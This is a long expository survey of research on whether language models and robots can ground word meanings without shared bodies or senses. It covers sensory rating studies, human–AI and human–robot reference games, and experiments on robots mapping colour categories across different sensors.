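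The results for taste suggest that images were not the only cause of GPT-4's closer agreement with people. People's taste ratings are almost uncorrelated with their vision ratings (a correlation of 0.01), yet the gap between model–human and human–human agreement on taste fell from 2.79 standard deviations with GPT-3.5 to 0.05 with GPT-4. The gap for smell fell from 2.26 to 0.30. Pictures of food may help a little with taste, but a larger or better-trained model probably also learns more from the same kind of text.

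Marjieh and colleagues found similar evidence in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024). They gave GPT models text descriptions of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, timbres, consonants and tastes, and had them judge how similar each pair was. The models' judgments correlated with people's in all six cases and reproduced the colour wheel. GPT-4's training on images gave it no particular advantage with colours. The study did not test smell or touch.

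When Xu and colleagues asked models how strongly they experienced a word through the senses, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. The ratings are therefore the models' predictions of other people's reports. Kelli made the same kind of prediction when she held an object up for her mother to see.

A child can learn what a flower smells like by smelling it once, but the models needed an enormous amount of text to do this well. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

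### Fanning coals, and other old failures

In 2023, Glenberg and Jones tested whether a model can work out what a person could do with an object, which ratings don't show. They asked about unusual uses of everyday objects, where someone lacks the usual tool and has to choose a substitute. The right choice depends on physical properties such as stiffness that people rarely mention in connection with that use. GPT-3 often chose objects that people would reject. Glenberg and Jones took this as evidence that understanding language requires a body, but GPT-4 could answer the same questions.

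GPT-4 succeeded without a body, so GPT-3's failure does not show that a body is necessary. GPT-4 was trained on pictures, which might show that an object is flat or bendy, and it was also a stronger model in other ways. The episode is now mostly of historical interest, but it is a good reason not to base a theory on the current model's failures.

More recent models still differ from people in what they mention without being asked. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 expected between two groups of people.

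In another task, the models listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers classified the answers as sensory or bodily, emotional or internal, social, or purely verbal associations, then compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer for each noun. The best correlation between models and people was about 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled each other much more than they resembled people. A second experiment with 236 other abstract words gave similar figures, and larger models were not reliably closer to people in either experiment.

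Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models know which words involve the senses or feelings but do not draw on this knowledge as people do when they answer freely. They doubt that training on more text will change this. The listing task shows a large gap between how models and people habitually answer. A model that answers "justice" with "law" and "fairness" may still know that injustice makes people angry, and will say so if asked. The words were also abstract, so we can conclude little from the task about words like "sandpaper" or "coffee". The paper does report that ratings on sensory scales lagged well behind people's for two small models, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters, but not for the strongest ones.

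The habit could matter more in conversation than in a test. Someone who tells a friend about a bereavement doesn't want to have to ask the friend to address the emotional side.

### Relating words, predicting people and handling things

Marmor's two kinds of knowledge are relating words and recognising their instances. Language models add a third ability, predicting what a person would say. With sandpaper, the first means judging that it is rougher than silk, the second means feeling two sheets and choosing the coarser one, and the third means predicting how strongly most people connect "sandpaper" with touch. GPT-3's colour numbers are evidence that it can relate words, and the ratings are evidence that models can predict people's answers. A text-only model cannot feel the sheets, however well it does the other two tasks.

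In most conversations, the model doesn't need to handle objects, because the person can. When the bear chases A in Bender and Koller's example, she is holding the sticks. She needs advice that accounts for how long sticks are, how easily they break and what bears dislike, and people write that sort of thing down. Bender and Koller say the task requires an accurate mapping between words and things, and A can supply that mapping because she already has it.

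The same division of labour works for smells. If someone asks whether their milk is still good, a model cannot smell it, but it can ask whether the milk smells sour or has lumps and draw the right conclusion from the answer. If someone can only say that their kitchen smells "odd", a model that predicts well how people describe smells can offer choices that the person can pick from, such as rotten eggs or burning plastic. If they pick rotten eggs, the model can warn them of a possible gas leak.

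This fails when the person cannot put the difference into words. Bakers sometimes tell beginners to knead dough until it feels like an earlobe, and a model can pass this on without having touched either. But a beginner who asks "does this feel right?" has to make the comparison themselves, and if they get it wrong, their message may not reveal the mistake. A human teacher would feel the dough. So at least one party to the conversation must be able to identify the thing being described, and the model needs to do so only when the person can't.

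### Grounding without a body

Some researchers accept that words need grounding, a connection to something outside language, but deny that this requires a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) make this argument about intelligence in general. They use five established definitions to identify four abilities that together make an agent intelligent: having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that all of these except prediction require grounding, and that none requires a body.

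They use "grounding" roughly as Harnad did, except that the things outside the symbols may be digital. An agent with goals needs grounding because it has to rank some states above others, and patterns among symbols don't show which states are better. They use "embodiment" to mean presence in physical space, so an agent that works in a digital environment can be grounded without being embodied. Their example is a language model that browses the internet, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools and tries to earn money by selling code, with a person's help.

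This is convincing for some words. An agent that deletes a file and then fails to find it has connected "delete" with what deleting does, and a person looking at the same folder can check that they both mean the same thing by the word. Having a humanoid robot's body would not strengthen that connection.

Ma and Narayanan's argument about causes is less convincing. They say that an agent has to act on its surroundings to learn what causes what, but astronomers found out what causes eclipses without acting on the sun or moon. Ma and Narayanan could fairly reply that the astronomers had pushed smaller things around as children, though this would give some support to the view that a body is needed at the start.

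Ma and Narayanan's view of prediction is hard to reconcile with that of Bender and Koller, whom they cite as the main defenders of the view that text alone cannot ground meaning. Ma and Narayanan say that models without any grounding can predict language well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. If so, the octopus could have fooled A for much longer than Bender and Koller thought. Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone can ground meaning, because their conclusion doesn't depend on the answer.

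They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their definitions, and it is about intelligence, not the ability to talk with people about physical things. They think an agent can be intelligent without physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects fall or how hard to grip them. On their view, a model that has never touched dough could be as intelligent as any baker and still have to ask the baker how the dough feels. They think an agent could in principle acquire physical intuition from images and sound, but concede that bodily experience may be the only practical way.

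## A person and a machine describing the same scene

When someone asks a language model about dough, only the person can feel it. A person and a robot can both look at the same table, but the person may see a green cup where the robot's software detects only a greenish patch that it can't name. If the person then asks for the cup, they have to work out together what "the cup" refers to.

### How two people settle on a name

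Psychologists study this problem with reference games, in which a director describes items and a matcher has to pick them out. In a 1986 experiment, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people play several rounds with tangrams, abstract figures that have no ordinary names. The director offered a description, the matcher accepted it or asked for more, and the director adjusted it until both were satisfied. According to *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the descriptions became shorter over the rounds, and pairs needed fewer turns to agree on them.

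Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explained this by saying that partners make the least joint effort that gives them enough understanding for their purpose. An air traffic controller needs to understand a pilot perfectly, but two people chatting in a checkout queue don't need to understand each other that well.

In 1996, Susan Brennan and Clark used the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between two people to see a thing in a certain way, which need not match what anyone else calls it. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a game with pictures of baskets. One pair tried several descriptions of an odd-looking basket in the first two rounds and had settled on "scary rodent" by the third, with the matcher supplying part of the phrase. Partners tend to keep a pact even when a more efficient description is available.

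Taking part in the conversation matters too. In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark had people listen in on reference games. The overhearers heard every word but picked out fewer of the right items than the matchers did, because they couldn't ask questions. They were people like the players, so knowing the same sorts of things as the speaker was evidently not enough to do as well as the matchers.

### A matcher who saw only what the software found

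In the classic games, both players could see the figures equally well. In *Towards Mediating Shared Perceptual Basis in Situated Dialogue*, Liu, Fang and Chai (2012) instead showed two human players different versions of a picture. The director saw photographs of everyday things, such as fruit and office supplies, scattered over a background. The matcher saw only what computer vision software had recovered from that picture. The software divided the picture into regions, measured their colours and shapes, and labelled each region as the known object with the most similar shape. If it mistook an apple for a pear, the matcher saw a drawing of a pear in the apple's place, with the apple's colour and size.

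The director had to tell the matcher the secret names of certain objects. Three pairs played with eight pictures each, which made 177 objects to name. The software had represented only 9 of them correctly, mislabelled 150 (84.7%), and missed the other 18 or merged them with something else.

The players coped by moving in small steps and relying on position. One director started with a red apple in the top right corner, waited for an "ok", and moved left to a cherry and then a kiwi before saying that the cherry was called Richard. In another game, the matcher volunteered that the top right held two rows of round or apple-shaped things, and later asked whether there were only three in the row. A phrase like "to the left of that" could then identify an object even if the players disagreed about what it was.

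Liu and colleagues wrote a program to do the matcher's job. The program represents the director's remarks as a graph, with a node for each thing mentioned and a link for each relation, such as "left of". It builds a second graph from the output of the vision software, then looks for the cheapest way to assign the things mentioned to the objects detected. The cost of assigning a mentioned thing a to a detected object a′ is

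C(a, a′) = −Σₖ ln fₖ(vₖ, v′ₖ)

Here k runs over attributes such as type, colour and position, vₖ is the director's word, v′ₖ is the software's value for the same attribute, and fₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the two fit. Links have penalties of the same form. The program adds up the penalties for all the nodes and links, plus a penalty for any mentioned thing that it leaves unassigned. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so one poor fit makes an object less likely without ruling it out.

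For example, in a picture 800 pixels high, an object y pixels below the upper edge scores 1 − y/800 for "top" if it is in the upper half, and 0 otherwise. An object at y = 80 scores 0.9 and gets a penalty of 0.105, while one at y = 360 scores 0.55 and gets a penalty of 0.598.

Suppose the director mentions "the apple at the top, left of the kiwi". The real apple is at y = 80, but the software has labelled it a ball. Another object, at y = 360 and to the right of the kiwi, is wrongly labelled "apple". Using invented numbers, let a label score 0.9 if it matches the director's word and 0.3 if it doesn't. By label and height alone, the real apple gets a penalty of 1.31 and the false one 0.70, so the program would choose the false one, which has the lower penalty. If "left of the kiwi" scores 0.9 for the real apple and 0.1 for the false one, the penalties become 1.41 and 3.01, and the program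 chooses correctly. It looks for the apple and the kiwi that together best fit the whole description, so it doesn't need to recognise the kiwi first.

The results show the same effect:

| What the vision software had done | Correct using properties only | Correct using properties and relations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the object | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Mislabelled the object | 58 of 150 (38.7%) | 99 of 150 (66%) |
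| Missed or merged the object | 6 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

For missed or merged objects, "correct" means that the program detected that something was wrong.

The 66% is the program's score, and Liu and colleagues don't report how well the human matchers did. The program was helped by people who had annotated the meaning of the director's remarks by hand. But it used nothing the matchers said, which handicapped it and put it in much the same position as Schober and Clark's overhearers.

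This is good evidence that a listener can often identify a thing without categorizing it the way the speaker does. But the program's and the director's versions of the picture had the same layout, seen from the same side, so "left" and "top" meant the same thing in each.

### A robot that says what it sees

Chai, She and colleagues tried a similar game with a real robot, a small humanoid called NAO, in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (2014). Each of 24 people sat in front of a table with ten objects and had to teach the robot the secret names of six. The researchers made 10% or 30% of the objects unrecognisable to the robot in half of the games, and 60% or 90% in the other half.

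They also varied how much the robot said. In the low-effort condition, it only accepted or rejected what it heard, with replies like "Got it" or "I don't see it". In the high-effort condition, it also described the object it was referring to, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric", and pointed to it, though its pointing was sometimes imprecise on a crowded table.

The game ended when the person believed the robot had learned all the names, or when the robot had learned nothing for three minutes.

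| Objects the robot could not recognise | Robot's replies | Games in which the person believed they had succeeded | Names the robot had right in those games (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 30% | Accept or reject only | 17 of 24 | 3.47 |
| 10% or 30% | Also described the object | 6 of 24 | 3.67 |
| 60% or 90% | Accept or reject only | 14 of 24 | 2.36 |
| 60% or 90% | Also described the object | 6 of 24 | 3.67 |

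When the robot recognised little and said little, people ended more than half of the games believing they had succeeded, but in those games the robot had learned fewer than half of the names on average. The robot's "Got it" reassured people much as the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" reassured A. When the robot described what it had in mind, people could notice its mistakes.

People's greater doubt was only partly due to better information. The robot's descriptions introduced new things into the conversation, which made it harder for the software to track what each word referred to. In the games with many unrecognisable objects, the software's accuracy at this fell from 74% to 61%. The descriptions' overall effect on how many names the robot learned was only marginally significant (p = 0.083).

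The clearest evidence comes from a second round, in which Chai and colleagues repeated the 53 unfinished games with a person correcting the robot's language processing. Players believed they had succeeded in 28 of them. In these games, a robot that recognised few objects learned 3.25 names if it only accepted or rejected, and 4.50 if it also described what it saw. A robot that recognised most objects learned 4.75 names by only accepting or rejecting. Poor recognition thus reduced learning by 1.5 names, and describing what it saw recovered 1.25 of them. This is a rough estimate from few games, and it excludes those that the players knew had failed, but it suggests that talking can make up for much of the difference in what two partners see.

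In one example dialogue, a person asked about a blue can behind a car. The robot replied that it saw no blue can, only an unknown blue object, and asked whether that was the one. After the person said yes and named the object, they could both refer to it, even though the robot still couldn't recognise it by sight.

### Which words a robot can rely on

A robot that often mistakes bottles for cups should rely less on the word "bottle" and more on the word "blue". Liu and Chai (2015), in *Learning to Mediate Perceptual Differences in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, had a program learn this from 147 dialogues recorded in the NAO experiment. Each kind of description has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies its score when the program looks for the best match. All weights start at 1. After each dialogue, the program receives the correct matches and calculates which weights would have ranked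 them above its wrong guesses. It then moves its weights halfway towards the new ones. If the weight calculated for object type after the first dialogue is 0.4, the program lowers that weight from 1 to 0.7.

After 20 dialogues, the weight for object type averaged 0.87 where the robot had recognised most objects and 0.45 where it had recognised few. The weight for colour stayed at 0.90 or above in both cases. The new weights raised the program's accuracy from 44.4% to 53.8% within five dialogues where recognition was poor, but made no difference where it was good.

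Liu and Chai then gave each word its own weight and deliberately distorted the robot's senses. They made every colour redder, greener and less blue, and moved every object 300 pixels to the left in an image 1,280 pixels wide. The weight for "orange" ended at 0.47 instead of 0.92 and the weight for "left" at 0.19 instead of 0.95, while "blue" was unaffected. The program could also revise what it counted as orange by averaging in the colours of the things that people called orange. When it made such revisions, the weights for the distorted words recovered, and accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.7%.

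The robot's senses were as distorted at the end as at the beginning, but it could use "orange" properly again because the distortion was regular, and regular differences can be learned. The wrong object labels were random, so the program could only give labels less weight.

The errors in this study were artificial, and the program always learned the right answer afterwards. A robot in a real conversation would have to ask for it, and the NAO experiment showed that people may confirm an understanding that doesn't exist.

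### Twelve baskets and GPT-5.2

Language models that accept images can describe objects far more fully than the software of 2012 could, but they have trouble with other parts of the game. Zeng and colleagues tested all four combinations of people and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, as director and matcher. The director saw pictures of 12 baskets in a certain order, and the matcher had to pick out the same baskets from a slightly larger set and put them in that order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in different orders and could type as many messages as they liked. The study included 32 human pairs, 39 mixed pairs and 18 pairs with GPT-5.2 in both roles.

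The table gives the average change from one round to the next, with an asterisk where it is statistically significant.

| Director | Matcher | Accuracy (percentage points) | Words | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | +4.0* | −74.9* | −4.1* |
| Human | GPT-5.2 | −1.1 | −129.1 | −5.7* |
| GPT-5.2 | Human | −15.3* | −24.7 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | −5.3* | +10.6 | −0.3 |

The human pairs started at 80% accuracy and finished above 90%, using fewer words each round. The GPT-5.2 pairs started higher, at 92%, but fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. Human directors with a GPT-5.2 matcher did worst in the first round and needed the most words and turns throughout. Human matchers with a GPT-5.2 director started at 85% and then did much worse.

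As matcher, GPT-5.2 tended to repeat whole descriptions where a person would type "ok", and it asked for confirmation whether or not anything was unclear. As director, it added new details to descriptions that had already worked, and after the first round it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. One human matcher spent two rounds working out with GPT-5.2 which of two very similar baskets it meant. In the third round, GPT-5.2 instead described a basket shaped like a cat's head. In the fourth, it described a basket the matcher had already placed, and when the matcher pointed this out, it replied that the placement was correct.

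Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground". I think this is too strong a conclusion about accuracy. They had switched off the model's reasoning (the text it can generate for itself before answering) so that people wouldn't have to wait for replies. In a small follow-up with reasoning switched on, two copies of GPT-5.2 scored between 83% and 100% in every round. Zeng and colleagues point out that the scores didn't rise steadily, but a pair that misplaces one basket out of twelve has little room to improve. Their conclusion is better supported on efficiency, because the models kept using long descriptions even with reasoning on.

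### Puzzle pieces and parked vans

Poelitz and colleagues designed their benchmark around a puzzle in which a Helper knows a target pattern of four pieces and a Worker has to build it from a set of 24, many of them similar. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, as either Helper or Worker. In half the games, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress after each move.

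Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see this progress. In earlier studies, human pairs without a shared view made up for it by talking more and asking more questions. The people and GPT-4.1 used about as many words without the shared view as with it, and they clarified and corrected less. They also didn't get better from one puzzle to the next, although the same pieces kept coming back. Poelitz and colleagues didn't test human pairs, so part of the contrast with the earlier studies may be due to the different task, or to typing instead of speaking.

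In some of the transcripts, repair fails. One person building the pattern asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 answered that it couldn't see their progress and went on to the next piece instead of asking them to describe what they had built. Another person told GPT-4.1 to turn a striped piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed the piece the old way again, and the person had to repeat the correction.

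A few pairs did agree on names. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by the numbers its software used for them, and some people adopted these, typing instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This resembles a conceptual pact, but only the people adapted, and they had to keep track of the numbers.

Misunderstandings also arise when two partners have the same kind of mind and body but different evidence. In the Map Task, one person guides another along a route, and their maps have slightly different landmarks. *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) gives the example of a guide whose map shows two parked vans and a follower whose map shows one. When the guide mentions "the parked van", the follower heads for the only van on their map, which is the wrong one.

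Zhu and colleagues asked language models to detect such problems from one map or from both. With the guide's map alone, the model Qwen 3.6 judged whether a description was ambiguous with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 72.5% with both maps. With the follower's map alone, its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms, was 0.17, compared with 0.63 with both maps. The follower's map does not show that there is a second van. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a single participant's view works better than both, but this is true only of the guide's view.

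A speaker can therefore prevent this kind of misunderstanding by checking their own view for a second van, without knowing what the listener sees. Determining whether the two people meant the same landmark was much harder, and Qwen's F1 was 0.41 at best.

### What people leave out when they instruct a robot

People also rely on a listener to work out what they haven't mentioned. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people leave out and how well robots handle the omissions. They studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. Because these models output only movements, they can't ask what somebody meant.

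Xu and Wu break a task down into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. They calculate three ratios for an instruction. Coverage is the share of these components that the instruction mentions. Groundedness is the share it specifies outright, without leaving the robot to work them out from the scene. Decomposition is the number of events it mentions separately, divided by the number required. For example, putting a banana and an apple in a bowl takes two events with six components. "Put the fruit in the bowl" covers all six, but the robot has to work out which two objects are the fruit, so coverage is 1, groundedness 4/6 and decomposition 1/2.

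Fifty people watched videos of 15 tasks and wrote down how they would ask another person to do them. They used an average of 9.1 words for tasks with one event and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more. Coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.74, groundedness from 0.89 to 0.27 and decomposition from 1.00 to 0.21. The principle of least joint effort would predict this, since a human listener can easily fill in what they leave out.

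Xu and Wu then tried different wordings of 120 simulated tasks on three models. The best model, π0.5, completed 38.0% of the tasks when the instruction spelled everything out. Its success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points when it had to find things from descriptions such as "the bin on the left", and by 11.1 points when the instruction omitted those descriptions. It fell by 15.2 points when the speaker expressed only a wish, such as "I want the objects sorted by color". For tasks that could be summed up in one phrase, such as "all the yellow objects", the success rate was 10.4 points lower with the phrase than with every step listed.

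The models were fairly good at using the scene they shared with the speaker, but much worse at working out what a wish implied or which steps a summary stood for. For the last two, a person would use general knowledge of tasks and of what people usually want.

However, π0.5 failed at 62% of the tasks even with complete instructions, so most of the failures had other causes. Two changes that added no information about the task raised success rates. For tasks with several steps, giving the commands one at a time raised the success rate of another model, π0-FAST, from 8.2% to 19.5%. Moving the arm back to its starting position between commands raised π0.5's success rate by a further 11.8 percentage points.

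### Different world models or poor repair?

When a person and a machine misunderstand each other, they may represent the scene differently, or they may fail to notice and correct an ordinary slip. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies help to separate these explanations. Both copies have the same world model, yet the pairs' accuracy fell from 92% to 77%, so something other than a difference in world models caused the drop. Losing track of the order and changing descriptions that had worked can explain at least part of it.

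Other results suggest that being alike does help. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from another company, the pairs got only 25% or 33% of the baskets right in the first round, depending on which model directed. They ran only one or two such games, so the cause could be something trivial. But Cameron Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2026 study over 50 rounds. Human pairs improved, and so did pairs of AI models, while mixed pairs did poorly. The players couldn't discuss a description and saw only which figure the matcher had picked and whether it was the intended one, so skill at asking questions can't explain the difference. The cause may be how people and models see the figures, or only how they word their descriptions.

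In a 2025 study by Zhengxiang Wang and colleagues, models read transcripts of human reference games, in which the players had already done all the repair. The models still picked out fewer of the right items than human overhearers had, and they didn't improve over the rounds, so poor repair can't explain these results either.

I think the decline over rounds comes mainly from models failing to keep track of what the partners have already settled. Poor first rounds and missed intentions are more likely to come from differences in what the partners see and know.

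An adapted version of Zeng and colleagues' basket game could test this by varying perception and repair separately, as Chai and colleagues did with their robot. In some games, both partners would get a written list of agreed names for the baskets. If a GPT-5.2 director and a human matcher still did worse each round, seeing the baskets differently could hardly be the cause. In other games, the partners would have only the pictures, but a human assistant would step in whenever a question or correction was needed. If accuracy then did not fall, the problem was poor repair.

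Researchers could also record what each partner takes each expression to mean. They have done this for 13,077 expressions in the Map Task, noting which landmark the guide intended and which one the follower understood. Similar records from people and machines could be used to count how often the partners understand an expression differently, how often either of them notices, and whether a correction lasts. If their world models differ, they should often misunderstand each other the first time they discuss certain kinds of things. If repair is poor, the same misunderstanding should persist after a question or return after a correction, as it did with GPT-4.1 and the striped piece.

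Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose that robots should keep such a record themselves, as an explicit model of the scene and of what the person wants. The robot and the person would update this model together as they work. A researcher, or the person in the conversation, could then check which object the robot takes "the cup" to be before it reaches for the wrong one. They report no experiment. They acknowledge that the model would have to be simple enough to update in real time and still rich enough to capture how people interact. They also acknowledge that most earlier systems of this kind relied on handcrafted descriptions that could not cope with the complexity of the real world.

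## Robots with different sensors and bodies

Misunderstandings are easier to study between two machines than between a person and a robot, because researchers can inspect what both machines have learned, which they can't do with a person. They can also give the machines different sensors and start them without any words, so any vocabulary the machines come to share can't have come from a common background.

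### A guessing game for cameras

The best-known experiment of this kind is Talking Heads, which first ran for four months in 1999. As Steels, Kaplan and colleagues describe in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, two steerable cameras faced a white board covered with coloured geometric shapes. The players were programs, called agents, that took turns controlling the cameras and travelled over the internet between sites in cities such as Paris, Brussels and Tokyo. They started with no words and no categories. A round went like this:

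1. Both agents look at the same shapes. Their software divides the picture into objects and measures each object's colour, position, size and so on.
2. The speaker chooses one object and looks for a category that fits it and none of the others, such as being on the left. If it has no such category, it makes one by dividing up the range of one of its measurements.
3. The speaker transmits its strongest word for that category, or makes up a word if it has none.
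4. The hearer looks up the word and points its camera at the object that fits best.
5. If the hearer is right, both agents strengthen the link they used between word and category and weaken competing links. If it is wrong, they weaken the link. The speaker then points at the object it meant, and the hearer stores a guess about what the word might mean.

A wrong guess in the last step can still lead an agent to the right object. For a long time, some agents used the word "bozopite" for shapes with a large area and others for wide shapes. Most large shapes are also wide, so the two groups usually pointed at the same thing. The difference became apparent only when they encountered tall, narrow shapes, and the agents eventually settled on one meaning.

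The population grew to just under 2,000 agents, which played 400,000 games. Each agent took part in about 400 games on average. The agents produced 8,000 words, of which about 100 made up a core vocabulary for concepts such as left, green and large. They had some help from members of the public, who could teach words to their agents through a website.

The two cameras stood in different places and never received quite the same picture. Steels and colleagues found that agents formed categories based on subtle differences in light, but these hardly spread because the light changed with the angle. The words that spread were for differences visible from both positions, although nobody had told the agents which differences those were.

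The game depended on reliable pointing. When a camera was knocked out of alignment, the agents received wrong feedback and their vocabulary broke down. In simulations, 20 agents formed no common vocabulary while pointing was very unreliable. They formed one once pointing was perfect, and kept it when pointing became as unreliable as before. The real robots evidently tolerated pointing errors less well than the simulated agents.

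Steels and colleagues believed that the agents' concepts had to be based on "similar sensory channels", and all their agents used cameras. The Talking Heads experiment therefore shows that agents can communicate when their viewpoints differ, but it did not test whether they can do so when their senses differ.

### Identical eyes, different colours

Similar senses may not be enough either. In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) simulated populations of ten agents with identical colour perception. The agents saw four colour chips at a time from a standard set of 1,269. They represented each chip by three numbers, for its lightness, its position on a red–green scale and its position on a yellow–blue scale.

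In this model, a colour category consists of one or more units, each tuned to a particular colour m. A unit responds to a chip x with strength

z(x) = exp(−½ Σᵢ ((xᵢ − mᵢ)/σ)²)

where i runs over the three numbers and σ sets how quickly the response fades. A chip at distance σ from m gets a response of 0.61, and one at twice that distance gets 0.14. The category adds up its units' responses, each multiplied by a weight, and a chip belongs to whichever category responds most strongly.

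The agents first practised alone. In each round, an agent had to find a category that covered one chosen chip and none of the other three. When it succeeded, it raised the weights of the units that had responded to the chip. When it failed, it usually created a new category centred on the chip if its success rate was below 95%, and otherwise added a unit for the chip to the best-matching category. All weights shrank slightly after every round, so unused categories faded away.

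Other populations played the guessing game as well. A new link between a word and a category had a strength of 0.5. After a successful round, the players strengthened the link they had used by 0.1 and weakened competing links by 0.1. After a failure, they weakened the link they had used by 0.1. If two words for a colour both start at 0.5 and the first succeeds three times in a row, the hearer's links then have strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. Success also raised the category's weights, so categories that nobody else understood tended to disappear.

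Agents that practised alone learned to tell colour chips apart almost perfectly, but they divided up the colours differently. Steels and Belpaeme measured the difference between two agents' categories on a scale where 0 means identical. For these agents, the difference averaged 9.2 to 9.8 within a population, hardly less than the 10.1 to 11.3 between separate populations. When agents played the guessing game together, the difference fell to between 0.30 and 0.55 within a population, and they understood each other about 90% of the time. Between populations that never met, it was still 3.8 to 6.1.

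Agents with identical eyes, the same learning rule and the same colour chips developed the same categories only when they talked to each other while the categories were forming. Agents that learned their colours first and the words later had categories too different for them to communicate well. Learning from photographs of real scenes, in which some colours are much more common than others, made the categories of agents that learned alone more similar, but differences remained. These results count against the idea that a humanlike body will give a machine humanlike concepts.

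The simulation provides less evidence about partners who perceive differently, because its agents all perceived the same way. Jameson objects in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that the procedure leaves out much of the important variation among people. For example, a population with some colour-blind members might settle on different categories or agree less well.

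### Two cameras and five colours

In *Mapping Grounded Object Properties across Perceptually Heterogeneous Embodiments* (2009), Zsolt Kira, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave two wheeled robots different cameras, so that they perceived colours differently. One had a cheap webcam and the other had a camcorder, which produced duller colours. Both learned five colours from the same objects in a laboratory, such as a blue recycling bin and a black trash can. Each robot stored a colour as up to three overlapping clusters of its own camera's readings and gave the colour an arbitrary label.

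With their own colour categories, the webcam robot classified 80.8% of the test images correctly and the camcorder robot 79.7%. When each robot applied the other's categories to its own readings, they scored 19.2% and 21.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five colours. Although the robots had learned the same five colours from the same objects, neither could use the other's raw descriptions to recognise them.

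Kira's remedy was to let both robots look at the same objects and count which of their categories occurred together. Suppose the webcam robot assigns an image to its category j. Let a be how well the image fits that category, and let b be how well the camcorder robot's picture of the same object fits its own category k. The image then contributes

min(a, b) / a

to the table entry for j and k. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, for instance, it contributes 0.5. The robot then translates each of its categories into the one with the highest entry in that row. The table below gives Kira's results, with the colour names filled in for the reader. The robots had only their arbitrary labels.

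| Webcam robot's category | Camcorder: brown | Camcorder: black | Camcorder: blue | Camcorder: grey | Camcorder: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | **0.48** | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Black | 0.00 | **0.49** | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Blue | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.60** | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Grey | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.16 | **0.29** | 0.09 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.31 | **0.43** |

All five translations were correct, even though one robot described colours by their red, green and blue content and the other by hue, saturation and brightness. White and grey came closest to being confused, because some white objects were dirty and some grey ones were pale.

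The robots translated between categories that a person had lined up in advance. Kira chose the training objects for each colour, outlined them in the images, and picked out the pairs of images that showed the same thing. If one robot had learned a single category for blue and green and the other had learned two, no entry in the table would have fully translated between them. Kira also did not test how accurately a robot classified images after translating its partner's categories.

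### When a property has no counterpart

The follow-up, *Inter-Robot Transfer Learning for Perceptual Classification* (Kira, 2010), paired a small robot that had only a camera with a larger one that also had a laser range finder. The robots learned to recognise 34 objects, including crates, whiteboards and other robots, by combining simpler properties. Both could detect colours and textures, but only the robot with the laser could detect whether something was round, flat, small or large.

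The table of co-occurrences correctly matched eight of the ten properties that both robots had. The mistakes involved textures, which tended to occur on the same objects, so the counts could not separate them well. With a smaller set of 64 views, collected by steering the robots by remote control to face the same object, the table correctly matched only five of the ten.

The four laser properties had no match on the camera robot, so Kira had it treat them as missing values and rely on the rest of the description. Using what its partner sent and no training images of its own, the camera robot recognised 74.0% of the instances of an object, and 73.7% of its identifications were correct. When it learned alone from five training images, the figures were 53.8% and 37.2%.

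The robots could also describe objects to each other using raw sensor values rather than properties. This helped as long as both measured colour the same way. When one used red, green and blue values and the other used hue, saturation and brightness, the raw descriptions failed completely and hampered the camera robot's later learning. Descriptions based on properties worked as well as before.

People have probably always communicated this way. When a cook tells a guest that a sauce is "salty", the cook passes on a category, and the guest interprets it through their own sense of taste.

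But a robot still can't measure a property that its sensors don't detect. The objects Kira used to teach "white" included a whiteboard and a small disc-shaped robot. A partner with a laser can tell them apart by size and shape, while the camera robot can use only colour and texture. It can be told that whiteboards are large, but it can't check whether the object in front of it is large.

### Places, seen by camera and by laser

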